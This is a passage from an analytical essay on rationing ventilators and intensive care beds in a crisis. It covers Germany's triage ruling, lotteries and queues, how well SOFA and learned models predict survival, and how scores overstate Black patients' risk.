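By the latest accounts, the states have discussed legislation but passed none. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called for uniform rules two days after the court published the decision (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). In December 2025, Wahlen, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government about its plans (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government replied that the states were discussing a joint approach and that all sixteen should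 have the same rules, but it gave no agreed content or timetable. In April 2026, the German Disability Council was still demanding legislation (Deutscher Behindertenrat, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*).

Software built around section 5c would now apply a rule that never legally existed, because the court's decision is retroactive. The law firm Heuking advises in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) that the rule can no longer bind doctors. A hospital would have to find and remove the rule, then perhaps install a new one for its state.

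The statute would have been hard to apply to software even while it was in force. It allowed doctors to consider only short-term survival and required them to ignore age, but a model usually predicts short-term survival better when it is given the patient's age. Deleting age from the data might not help much, since kidney function and many other measurements change with age. The two doctors' examinations would also have been less independent if both doctors had seen the same risk score first.

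The ban on taking care away from a patient would have had a larger effect because it would have outlawed daily reassignment. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, daily reassignment mattered more than the neural network.

### Doctors who want different scores

Intensive care doctors disagree about whether crisis standards should use physiological scores such as SOFA at all. In a conference debate reported by CHEST Physician, a magazine for lung and critical care specialists, Chenell Donadee of the University of Pittsburgh defended the scores as practical, consistent and legally sound. She admitted that the evidence for them is imperfect, but argued that a system with some evidence is better than one with none.

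Randy Wax, of Queen's University in Canada, disagreed. He argued that the H1N1 flu and COVID-19 pandemics showed that these scores predict death inaccurately and can't reliably identify who will benefit from scarce care. He wanted hospitals to share data and use software to develop new scores for each disease as it spreads, rather than go back to unaided judgement. Naomi George, of the University of New Mexico, called crisis standards an unmitigated failure of implementation, but she also wanted more sophisticated scores, adjusted to what each hospital can provide, and perhaps a third party to make some of the decisions instead of doctors.

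All three would keep some form of calculation, so a doctor who wants to drop SOFA may be asking for more software. Donadee's argument that some evidence is better than none holds only if that evidence shows that a score does better than chance for a hospital's own patients, which Wax doubts.

### Someone has to own the choice

Some people think a machine should not rank patients, however accurate its scores are. Mukesh Kapila, a doctor and former United Nations humanitarian official, makes the same argument about ranking people for aid in The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026). Aid agencies face a similar problem to hospitals, but on a much larger scale. By Kapila's figures, the UN now gives priority to 88 million of the roughly 500 million people in dire need.

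Kapila argues that people disagree about what saving lives should mean when resources are scarce, and that computation can't settle the disagreement. A system that seems to settle it only uses the factors that are easy to measure, and it imposes somebody's values while looking neutral. He also argues that choosing is a moral act. He concedes that aid workers already rank people with severity scores and spreadsheets, which he calls "a kind of AI run by hand". But he thinks the burden should remain "humanly unbearable". A person who does the ranking feels its weight, whereas nobody is troubled by the result if a machine takes over.

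Part of what Kapila has in mind is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, because he did it, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing more than the bystander. Similarly, a triage officer who gives the ventilator to Ruth may have made the right decision and still owe Maya's parents at least a visit and an honest explanation, whereas a program has no such relationship with them.

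Whether this counts against using a program depends on what the burden achieves. It doesn't help Maya, who dies either way, and it may drive exhausted doctors out of the profession. Kapila would probably answer that people who feel the burden of rationing work harder to end it. That is plausible, but his essay gives no evidence for it, and officials who never meet the patients may feel very little of that burden.

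His point about values is sound, though it applies to some systems more than others. The reduced weight that Grand-Clément and colleagues gave to an excluded patient's death is a contested value hidden in a calculation. But when a program applies priorities that a parliament has debated and voted on, legislators have made the choice, not the computation, and those who voted for the priorities can take responsibility for them.

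The cases of two refugees in Kapila's essay suggest a more practical test, which is whether someone dealing with a machine can reach a person with the power to change the decision. Razia was wrongly removed from a food register in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, and a chatbot got her reinstated the same day by taking her case to a human official. An automated system cut off Azmat, an elderly man who could not update his biometric data, and he had nobody to appeal to.

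### A lottery or a queue at the hospital door

A hospital that refuses to rank patients still needs a way to decide who gets a scarce ventilator. The two usual proposals are a lottery and first come, first served.

The best-known philosophical argument for a lottery comes from John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines a drug that can save either one person who needs the whole supply or five who need a fifth each. He says he would toss a coin, because nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the six would lose only their own life, and a coin toss gives each of them the same chance to keep it.

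The same choice arises over time with ventilators. Suppose Maya would need one for three weeks, and three patients who each need it for a week will arrive one after another. Holding it for them could save three people instead of one. To prevent discrimination, Utah and Arizona now forbid officers to consider how long a patient will need a resource, so they accept part of Taurek's conclusion, though for a different reason. But the three patients who would die also have families, and most people find his conclusion hard to accept when the numbers are large.

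The Deutscher Behindertenrat comes close to rejecting ranking altogether. Under its proposal, doctors would ask whether each patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care. If more patients pass than there are beds, doctors may not compare their chances, because the council thinks the comparison invites discrimination. Ruth, Daniel and Maya would all pass. The council does not name a method for choosing among them, but either a lottery or a queue would satisfy its rule.

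Patients don't arrive all at once, so a lottery needs some design. One workable version goes like this:

1. A doctor confirms that the patient needs a ventilator and could survive with one.
2. A clerk draws a random number for the patient, with a witness, so that nobody can quietly draw again.
3. When a ventilator becomes free, it goes to the waiting patient with the lowest number.
4. Patients keep the ventilator until they recover or die, or until doctors judge that treatment has become futile.

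If Ruth draws 61, Daniel 12 and Maya 40, Daniel gets the ventilator. A patient who arrives an hour later and draws 5 goes ahead of Maya. Step 1 still needs medical judgement, and a doctor who undervalues disabled people's lives can do harm there too.

When doctors can tell who is more likely to survive, a lottery saves fewer people than treating those patients first. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, it also saved fewer than the ordinary points system. A weighted lottery is a compromise. If the three patients got tickets in proportion to their chances of survival (80%, 65% and 40%), Ruth would win 43% of the time, Daniel 35% and Maya 22%. Over 100 such cases, about 66 people would survive, compared with 62 under an equal lottery and 80 if Ruth always went first. But a weighted lottery relies on survival predictions, which the equal lottery was meant to avoid.

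First come, first served is simpler. A clerk records when each patient was found to need a ventilator, and the next one goes to whoever has waited longest. Nobody has to predict anything or compare patients, and staff can run it with a clipboard when the computers are down. No doctor has to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, which many people think is worse than never giving the first patient one. Section 5c would have worked partly like a queue, because a patient who got a bed early in a surge could keep it even if someone with a far better chance of survival arrived the next day.

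But arrival times are not random. Patients who live near a large hospital, own a car or have a doctor in the family tend to arrive first. The Arizona complaint describes patients moved from Navajo and Hopi communities to cities in the south of the state, and under a strict queue the length of that journey could decide who lives. People who avoid infection for months may also fall ill only when every ventilator is in use. A regional register that ranked patients by when any clinic first recorded their need would remove some of this advantage, but people who see a doctor early would still be ahead. Without a register, a bed can go to whoever phones as it opens, as the Idaho clinician described.

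Leaving the decision to doctors without any rule doesn't avoid ranking either. Medical experts told the German court that intensive care decisions can involve "subjective elements", and several said professionals often misjudge disabled people's lives and hold stereotypes they aren't aware of. The Minnesota clinician who chose the patient of about 50 over the 80-year-old ranked them by some standard, possibly age, but wrote no rule down. Donna Jeffrey could challenge Arizona's five-year criterion because the state had published it, while the 80-year-old had no published criterion to challenge and may never have known about the choice.

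## How well scores and models predict who will live

Ranking patients by expected survival saves more lives than a lottery or a queue only if doctors can tell who is likely to survive. In March 2026 the Society of Critical Care Medicine, a professional body for intensive care staff, published *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026). Its 21-member panel, which included doctors, nurses, ethicists, and patient and family representatives, wanted to base its recommendations on evidence instead of expert opinion, but could make only one. The panel suggested involving palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying, to help shorten their stay, and rated the certainty of the evidence for this as very low.

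The panel made "no recommendation" on five other matters. These included whether a hospital short of intensive care beds should use a formal triage tool, and whether doctors' judgement works better than treating patients first come, first served.

The panel did not advise against scores, but it found too little evidence to say whether patients do better with them. Evidence is also lacking for relying on a doctor's judgement or a queue instead. Most research has addressed the narrower question of how well a score predicts death among patients who all received treatment.

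Researchers usually measure how well a score predicts survival in two ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the score gives a random patient who dies a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted death rates match observed ones. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a score that put every patient's risk at half its true value would rank patients as well as possible but be badly calibrated.

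### SOFA in COVID-19 patients

*COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* (Raschke, Rangan and colleagues, 2022) tested SOFA at the moment when a triage officer would have to choose. The study covered 2,440 COVID-19 patients put on ventilators in 18 intensive care units, mostly in Arizona, between June 2020 and March 2021. SOFA scores based on the worst readings from the 48 hours before intubation had an AUROC of 0.59. APACHE IVa, a general intensive care model with 145 variables, reached 0.67. The researchers also fitted their own model, C-TIME, to half of the patients. It uses 11 variables, including age, sex, blood oxygen and days already spent on oxygen support, and it reached 0.75 in the other half.

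SOFA was worse at estimating patients' risk of death than at ranking them by it. The median predicted risk was 18%, but 65% of patients died. Pittsburgh's 2021 policy sorts patients into four bands by predicted risk, and the lowest-risk band is for risks under 25%. A hospital using SOFA's predictions would have put most of these patients in that band, although their actual death rate fell in the third.

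*Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* (Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a Miami study of 20,045 hospital admissions, reported much more favourable results. SOFA's AUROC was 0.835 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.810 for the rest. Calibration was good for the COVID-19 patients, but for the others SOFA underestimated deaths among low-risk patients and overestimated them among those at moderate risk. Only about a third of all patients who scored 12 or more died, although the original Pittsburgh policy put those patients in its worst band. SOFA's developers wrote in 1996 that they designed the score to describe organ failure and "not to predict outcome".

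The two studies disagree largely because they looked at different patients. Most people admitted to a hospital are at low risk of dying, and any sensible score can separate them from those at high risk. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill and 1% of them die, while 100 are severely ill and 50% of them die. A score that only separates mild from severe illness has an AUROC of 0.90 across the hospital. But among the 100 severely ill patients, the ones who need ventilators, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same number.

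Miami's figures also fell, though less steeply, when Gershengorn and colleagues looked only at patients on ventilators. Two multi-hospital studies also focused on the very ill. *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) used records from 68 American hospitals, and *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) used records from 22 in the Midwest.

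| Study | Patients | AUROC of SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| Gershengorn and colleagues | All admissions with COVID-19 | 0.835 |
| Gershengorn and colleagues | All admissions without COVID-19 | 0.810 |
| Gershengorn and colleagues | On ventilators, without COVID-19 | 0.792 |
| Gershengorn and colleagues | On ventilators, with COVID-19 | 0.713 |
| Jezmir and colleagues | On ventilators from the first day of intensive care, with COVID-19 | 0.64 |
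| Raschke and colleagues | About to go on ventilators, with COVID-19 | 0.59 |
| Hermsen and colleagues | Starting life support, 90% with COVID-19 | 0.54 |

The Miami figures for ventilated patients come from only 629 admissions, and the gap between patients with and without COVID-19 could be due to chance. The lower half of the table is a better guide to how SOFA would have performed in a ventilator shortage during the pandemic.

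Hermsen and colleagues found that adding a patient's age to SOFA improved its predictions. Among patients under 40, SOFA alone predicted that 13% would die, and 5% did. Among those over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died. They fitted a combined score to the Chicago-area hospitals in their sample:

combined score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

Each extra decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. At the St. Louis hospitals, which had supplied no data for fitting the combined score, that score had an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.54 for SOFA alone, and its predictions matched the observed death rates well. When the team sorted patients into New York's three SOFA bands, the AUROC was 0.51.

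The formula reverses the order of Ruth, Daniel and Maya. Ruth, who is 71 with a SOFA score of 5, gets 18.8, Daniel gets 15.8 and Maya gets 11.6, which puts Maya first and Ruth last. The example assumed that Ruth had the lowest risk of dying, as her SOFA score suggests, but a real triage officer would have only the scores to go on. SOFA alone would put Ruth first and the formula would put Maya first, and the formula has the better record of predicting who will live. Many American states could not easily adopt it, however, because they have removed age from their protocols on the advice of federal civil rights officials. Those states have accepted a less accurate ranking to avoid openly counting age.

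Intensive care specialists have since revised SOFA to reflect current practice (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*). The revision may not improve prediction much. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* describes machine-learning models built on each version for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In patients from outside the original data, the model built on the new version reached 0.743 and the model built on the old one reached 0.720, a difference that could be due to chance.

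### How many lives a better score would save

An AUROC can be turned into a number of lives, at least for a simple shortage. Suppose that 200 patients like those in the Raschke study arrive in random pairs, with one ventilator for each pair, and that anyone refused a ventilator dies. If a share m of them would die even on a ventilator, then

survivors per ventilator = (1 − m)² + 2m(1 − m) × AUROC

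The first term covers pairs in which either patient would survive if given the ventilator, so either choice saves someone. The second covers pairs in which only one patient would survive with it. In the remaining pairs, both would die even with it. If m is 65%, about 12 of every 100 pairs have two potential survivors, 46 have one and 42 have none, so the choice affects whether someone is saved in fewer than half of the cases.

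| How the hospital chooses | AUROC | Survivors from 100 ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 35 |
| SOFA | 0.59 | 39 |
| APACHE IVa | 0.67 | 43 |
| C-TIME | 0.75 | 46 |
| Perfect foresight | 1.00 | 58 |

Compared with a coin toss, allocating by SOFA saves four more people and allocating by C-TIME saves 11 more. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors will prefer either score to a coin toss. But four more survivors is a modest gain for giving up equal chances, and someone who already leaned towards a lottery could reasonably reject SOFA. Rejecting C-TIME is harder because more people would die as a result.

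Even C-TIME would sometimes be badly wrong about individuals. It gave 141 patients in the test group a 90% or higher risk of death, and 13 of them lived. That is roughly the share it predicted would live, so the model was working as intended. SOFA gave no patient a risk that high.

### From scores to protocols

Protocols usually group scores into bands, which creates ties. Jezmir and colleagues simulated triage by drawing random groups of two or five patients from their 2,272 and using a protocol to pick one. They skipped groups in which everyone had lived or everyone had died, and counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient was alive after 28 days. New York's protocol uses SOFA bands alone, and Colorado's adds points for other illnesses.

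| Protocol | Pairs decided without a lottery | Correct choices in pairs | Groups of five decided without a lottery | Correct choices in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 51% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| Colorado (adapted) | 77% | 67% | 58% | 70% |

New York's protocol chose correctly in 61% of groups of five, but almost entirely by luck, because a lottery settled 94% of those cases. A lottery does that well because a group of five often contains several people who will live. Colorado's protocol beat chance by about nine percentage points in groups of five and by 17 in pairs. When the team broke New York's ties by age instead of by lottery, New York's protocol chose correctly in 71% of groups of five, matching Colorado's. Colorado's protocol was less accurate for Black patients than for white ones.

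Protocols built on the same score can also give different patients the lowest priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and the original White and Lo policy to 40,439 intensive care admissions of patients on ventilators. New York's guideline put 9% in the lowest priority group and White and Lo's put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both. Of the patients New York's guideline ranked lowest, 39% survived, compared with 56% of those White and Lo's ranked lowest.

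New York's guideline has had the most testing. Researchers applied it to a random sample of 205 adults whom three New York City hospitals had put on ventilators in spring 2020. Under the guideline, 117 of them (57%) would have been denied a ventilator or had it taken away. In reality, 28 of those 117 (24%) survived, compared with 37 of the other 88 (42%). The guideline sorted people better than chance in this sample, but 28 survivors would have been denied a ventilator or lost it.

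*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) followed a shortage day by day and found the opposite. In a simulated 15-day crisis with 674 patients, about 164 people lost a ventilator or never got one. In reality, 44.4% of them survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who would have received the freed ventilators. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06), so the guideline may not have been worse than chance, but there was no sign that it would save lives.

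The trouble came mainly from withdrawing ventilators. Nearly half of the people who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had a moderate organ failure score, or a low one that had stopped improving. About 61% of these patients survived. The guideline treated a lack of recent progress as a bad sign, but a patient with fairly healthy organs after a week on a ventilator may just be recovering slowly.

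Walsh and colleagues then ranked patients within the lowest priority group by that day's SOFA score. More people lost ventilators under the new version (188), but only about a quarter of them would otherwise have lived. By that count, the number of people who lost ventilators and would otherwise have lived fell from 73 to about 47. The team devised and tested the change on the same patients, so it would probably help less with other patients. Still, a small correction to a fixed rule made a large difference, and finding it required running the rule on real records. Walsh and colleagues have left the results of their larger simulation of eight policies for a later paper.

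The 2023 simulation also shows how missing measurements can raise a patient's priority. Patients' records often lacked some of the measurements that SOFA needs, and the researchers followed common practice by scoring each missing part as zero, the normal value. A program that did the same would give some patients priority for ventilators because they hadn't been tested. Almost a third of the patients in the top priority group were missing at least three of the six parts. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the lowest priority group.

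### Sorting accuracy at the scene

*METASTART* (2021) describes START as the most popular method for sorting disaster victims worldwide, but notes that its accuracy was not well known. Researchers measure over-triage, which puts a victim in a more urgent group than the injuries justify, and under-triage, which puts a victim in a less urgent one. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* gives the generally accepted limits in routine practice as 35% for over-triage and 5% for under-triage.

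Under-triage is usually far above that. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* summarises an American study that applied START to 100 injured patients. START sorted 12% of them too high and 33% too low, and gave a red tag to only about 14% of the patients who should have had one. SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment or transport) is a newer American method that has responders treat some problems, such as heavy bleeding, as they sort. In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, a nurse with no SALT training sorted 100 patients, 5% of them too high and 33% too low. Most of those sorted too low were people with serious injuries whom the nurse tagged green. One untrained nurse is a poor test of SALT, but untrained staff may well do the sorting when a disaster overwhelms a hospital.

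These percentages are shares of all patients. A tougher measure is the share of people needing an immediate lifesaving procedure whom the method missed. On records from a civilian trauma registry, START missed 71% of them. A newer British method, the Modified Physiological Triage Tool, missed 42%, but two thirds of the people it flagged did not need such a procedure, compared with 45% for START. Which method is better depends on how many ambulances are available. If there are plenty, responders should prefer the one that misses fewer people. With two ambulances and forty victims, people flagged by mistake could take places from those who need them.

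*A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes a study that compared the START tags paramedics gave after a train crash with what the victims turned out to need. START identified everyone who belonged in the red group, but there were so few of them that its true detection rate could have been anywhere from 16% to 100%. It put many victims in groups that were too urgent but still ranked them fairly well, since a victim with worse injuries had an 81% chance of getting a more urgent tag than one with lesser injuries.

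*Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (2022) pooled studies of trauma registries and found that Triage Sieve, another widely taught method, was less accurate than START. No method has performed best everywhere. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues, 2025) found four reviews of the subject that qualified. It concludes that AI improves both speed and precision, but only two of the four reviews dealt with AI, and the comparisons it draws on come mostly from simulations and old records.

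Some of the newest triage methods are designed for speed. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports simulated incidents in which police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff sorted casualties in teams of ten. Teams took 10.2 seconds per casualty with the new British tool and 40.5 seconds with the health service's standard one. At those rates, a team would sort 60 casualties in about 10 minutes instead of 40. In the Sacco example, a gunshot victim with a score of 7 lost more than half their chance of survival in 30 minutes, so a quick method could save more people than a slower one that makes fewer mistakes.

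### Learned models in emergency departments and disasters

Learned models have better figures than any of these scores. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. Four of the studies tested models that predict which adults in an emergency department will deteriorate or need critical care, and the pooled AUROC was 0.874. The four results varied considerably, and Ashour and El-Banna estimate that a similar study in a new setting would probably find an AUROC between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUROC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

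That is an advantage for sorting people who walk into an emergency department. But the 0.874 can't be compared with SOFA's 0.59, because an emergency department is like the hypothetical hospital with 900 mildly ill patients. Much of the 0.874 comes from distinguishing cases as different as a heart attack and a sprained ankle, and a triage officer with one ventilator left doesn't need help with that.

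Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUROC doesn't show that a model leads to better decisions at the cut-off a hospital would use, or that patients do better. They estimate that AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. These projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the hospital sets the cut-off. The trade is probably a good one on an ordinary day, when a false alarm takes up some staff time, but in a shortage a false alarm can leave somebody who needs a bed without one.

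Evidence from actual disasters is very thin. Msheik (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, counted how researchers had tested the systems in 168 studies.

| Type of test | Studies |
|---|---|
| Internal experiments | 57 |
| None, or none reported | 34 |
| Simulation | 31 |
| Old records or datasets | 19 |
| Outside data or real cases | 13 |
| In real use, with results collected as events happened | 2 |

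Research is growing quickly, with 69 of the 168 studies published in 2024 and 2025, but most of it involves building models and tools. Only 16 studies were about allocating resources. The two tests in real use are too few to support any general claim about how such systems perform when a disaster has disrupted power, networks and staffing. The lack of real tests is partly unavoidable, because disasters are rare and can't be scheduled. But a hospital could run a model during an ordinary winter flu season, without using it to guide care, and compare its predictions with what happened. Few of these studies did anything like that.

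### Predicted death and benefit from treatment

An accurate prediction of death can still be a poor guide to who should get a bed. In the version of the example where Ruth might recover on an oxygen mask, she ranks first under the SOFA bands although she has the least to gain from the ventilator. Ranking patients for intensive care beds by risk can even save fewer people than a lottery.

Suppose there are 200 patients and 100 intensive care beds. Half of the patients have a 95% chance of surviving in intensive care and 85% on an ordinary ward. The other half have a 60% chance in intensive care and 10% on the ward.

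| Who gets the 100 beds | Survivors, healthier half | Survivors, sicker half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the lowest predicted risk | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| Patients chosen by lottery | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Patients with the most to gain | 85 | 60 | 145 |

If all 200 patients had gone to intensive care, a score that distinguished the two halves would have had an AUROC of 0.75, the same as C-TIME's. Yet a hospital that used it to give priority to the lowest-risk patients would have 20 more deaths than one that drew lots. The score predicts deaths correctly, but the hospital would be wrong to use risk as a stand-in for benefit, and a better predictor would not correct that mistake.

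Triage officers already guard against this to some extent by considering only people who seem to need the resource. But deciding who needs it means judging what would happen without it. A hospital could look for evidence by comparing similar patients who got different treatment, for example because a ward happened to be full. Doctors tend to send their sickest patients to intensive care, however, so a simple comparison could make intensive care look useless or even dangerous.

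The same confusion can arise in rescue work, which accounts for 27 of the studies in Msheik's review. Suppose a program examines drone pictures after an earthquake at three in the morning. It rates an office block as 95% likely to have collapsed and a block of flats as 60% likely. The office has one guard inside and the flats have 40 residents. If a quarter of the people in a collapsed building are alive and trapped, a team can expect to find about 0.2 people at the office and six at the flats. A program that ranks buildings by their chance of collapse would still send the team to the office first, even if its estimates were accurate. Ranking by distress messages has a similar weakness, since people who are unconscious or have no phone signal can't send any.

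A model's predictions can also reflect the shortage itself. In C-TIME, each extra day of steroids or of oxygen support through a mask or nasal tube raises a patient's predicted risk. Patients who died had spent a median of eight days on such support before going on a ventilator, compared with two days for survivors. Raschke and colleagues suspect that doctors kept trying other treatments for longer when hospitals were crowded, so the patients who went on ventilators were those whom nothing else had helped. That is a sound reason to expect more deaths among them. But if a hospital used the model to ration ventilators, a patient who had waited six days because none was free would have a worse score than on the first day, partly because of the wait, and might miss out on the next ventilator too.

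### New diseases

A new disease can change which measure best predicts death. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* compares two groups of patients. Among 2,648 people with COVID-19 at a health system in the northeastern United States, age alone had an AUROC of 0.795 and clearly outperformed SOFA. Among 75,601 intensive care patients from 2014 and 2015, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.735 and age only 0.628. Planners choosing between the two on the evidence available in 2019 would have chosen SOFA, the worse predictor for COVID-19 patients in 2020. The virus does not explain all of the reversal, because the first group included everyone admitted to hospital with COVID-19 and the second included only people in intensive care.

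New treatments can also make a model rank patients wrongly. Suppose that two patients have a 60% and a 45% risk of dying, and a new drug halves the first patient's risk but does nothing for the second. The first patient's risk is now lower, at 30%, but a model fitted before the drug arrived still rates the second patient as more likely to survive. This could have happened in June 2020, when a British trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives and hospitals quickly adopted it. Raschke and colleagues started their study that month for this reason. They warn that earlier COVID-19 models, fitted to many patients who never had steroids, may not fit later patients.

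To solve this, Randy Wax proposed in the debate among intensive care doctors that a new model be fitted as the disease spreads. That can be slow. The C-TIME team collected data on its last patients in March 2021 and published its model in July 2022, more than two years after New York's worst weeks. With AI systems now doing much of the programming and analysis, a hospital could probably fit such a model in a day. But it would still have to wait for patients to recover or die, which often takes weeks for those on ventilators.

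Small numbers of patients also make a score's accuracy hard to measure. If a hospital has outcomes for 100 ventilated patients, of whom 65 died, and a score's AUROC among them is 0.60, a standard approximation puts the true figure between 0.49 and 0.71, so the score could be no better than chance or nearly as good as C-TIME. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to between 0.56 and 0.64. Few hospitals would see that many in a single wave, so they would have to pool their records during the surge. The Miami hospitals had part of what this requires, because their record system began calculating a SOFA score for every patient every hour on 15 June 2020.

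## Who is ranked last under each rule

Hospitals that pool their records can see how well a score works for their patients as a whole and which patients it ranks last. A score can rank members of one group last more often because the group is sicker or because the score overstates the group's risk. Correcting an overstated risk does not reduce the number of survivors and can increase it, but giving a sicker group equal access usually means that fewer people survive.

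### Sicker patients and overstated risks

Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators for 200 patients, and anyone who doesn't get one dies. A simple score divides the patients into low risk, of whom 20% would die even on a ventilator, and high risk, of whom 80% would. Low-risk patients get ventilators first.

Half of the 200 patients form a comparison group. The other half are either a sicker group or an equally ill group in which the score wrongly labels 20 low-risk members as high risk, perhaps because their creatinine has been harmlessly high all their lives.

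| Group of 100 | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk | Deaths among "high risk" patients if treated | AUROC | Get a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60 | 40 | 80% | 0.79 | 60 |
| Sicker group | 40 | 60 | 80% | 0.79 | 40 |
| Overscored group | 40 | 60 | 60% | 0.69 | 40 |

The score is equally accurate for the sicker group and the comparison group, and its predictions match the death rates in both. Yet the sicker group gets 40 ventilators instead of 60. Among people who would live if treated, the hospital turns away 27% of the sicker group's members and 14% of the comparison group's.

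If the hospital gave each group 50 ventilators, ten would go to high-risk members of the sicker group, and two of those ten would live. Eight people in the comparison group who would otherwise have lived would die, so total survivors would fall from 80 to 74.

Correcting the labels of the overscored group has no such drawback. Each group would then have 60 low-risk patients, and if those patients drew lots for the 100 ventilators, 80 people would survive, as before. With 120 ventilators, the correction would save about ten more people, because the hospital would no longer pass over low-risk patients by mistake.

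The conflict between calibration and equal access doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any group,

average predicted risk = ∫₀¹ (share of the group with a predicted risk above t) dt

If two groups had equal shares above every cut-off, their average predicted risks would be equal. With a calibrated score, a group's average predicted risk equals its death rate. So if the groups' death rates differ, their access must differ at some cut-offs. The shares might happen to match at the cut-off where a hospital runs out of ventilators, but the hospital can't plan on that.

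An AUROC calculated separately for each group can miss overscoring. Adding two SOFA points to everyone in a group doesn't change their order within the group, so the AUROC stays the same even though the whole group moves down the hospital's list.

### Black and white patients with the same SOFA score

The largest studies found that SOFA scores overestimated Black patients' risk of death. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared 16,688 intensive care stays by Black patients with 95,197 by white patients at American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median SOFA score was 4 in both groups. Pittsburgh's original top priority band, for scores under 6, included 66.9% of the Black patients and 68.0% of the white patients, so access was nearly equal. But 2.7% of the Black patients in that band died, compared with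 3.8% of the white patients, so a well-calibrated score would have put more Black patients in the band.

White patients more often had orders limiting their treatment, which could have raised their death rate. The difference remained among patients receiving full treatment. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

To estimate how many Black patients SOFA wrongly moved down, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two SOFA points, which made those who qualified die at the same rate as white patients who qualified. In a shortage so severe that only Pittsburgh's top band gets care, this change would let in 2,601 more Black patients, or 15.6% of all Black patients. In a mild shortage, it would let in 379 more, over half of the 669 Black patients the protocol would otherwise exclude.

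The larger figure probably overstates the error, because average death rates can match even when patients near the cut-off face different risks. Among patients who scored 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients died, slightly below the 12.4% of white patients. Moving Black patients with scores of 6 and 7 into the top band would put them well ahead of white patients whose risk was almost the same.

*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) used a different sample, 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. It calculated from observed deaths that SOFA bands would wrongly keep 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. It also tested LAPS2, the learned model that Pittsburgh's 2021 policy suggests. LAPS2 predicted deaths better than SOFA (AUROC 0.76 against 0.68) and was better calibrated, but it still overestimated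 deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients.

SOFA is similar to other severity scores in this respect. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared it with APACHE IVa and OASIS. All three predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially for African American and Hispanic patients. The AUROCs showed no systematic pattern, so a hospital that checked only those could have concluded that the scores were fair.

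### Scores during the pandemic

*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven hospital system. Within a day of admission, 19.8% of Black patients had a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13.5% of white patients and 10.9% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and other illnesses, the odds of a score of 6 or more were 1.49 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.99).

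Tolchin and colleagues at Yale didn't compare these scores with deaths, so their result can't show whether Black patients were sicker or overscored. They tentatively suggest that discrimination had made Black patients distrust hospitals and come in later. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* did look at deaths, in another group of COVID-19 patients. Black patients again had higher SOFA scores, but the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, which is the pattern overscoring would produce.

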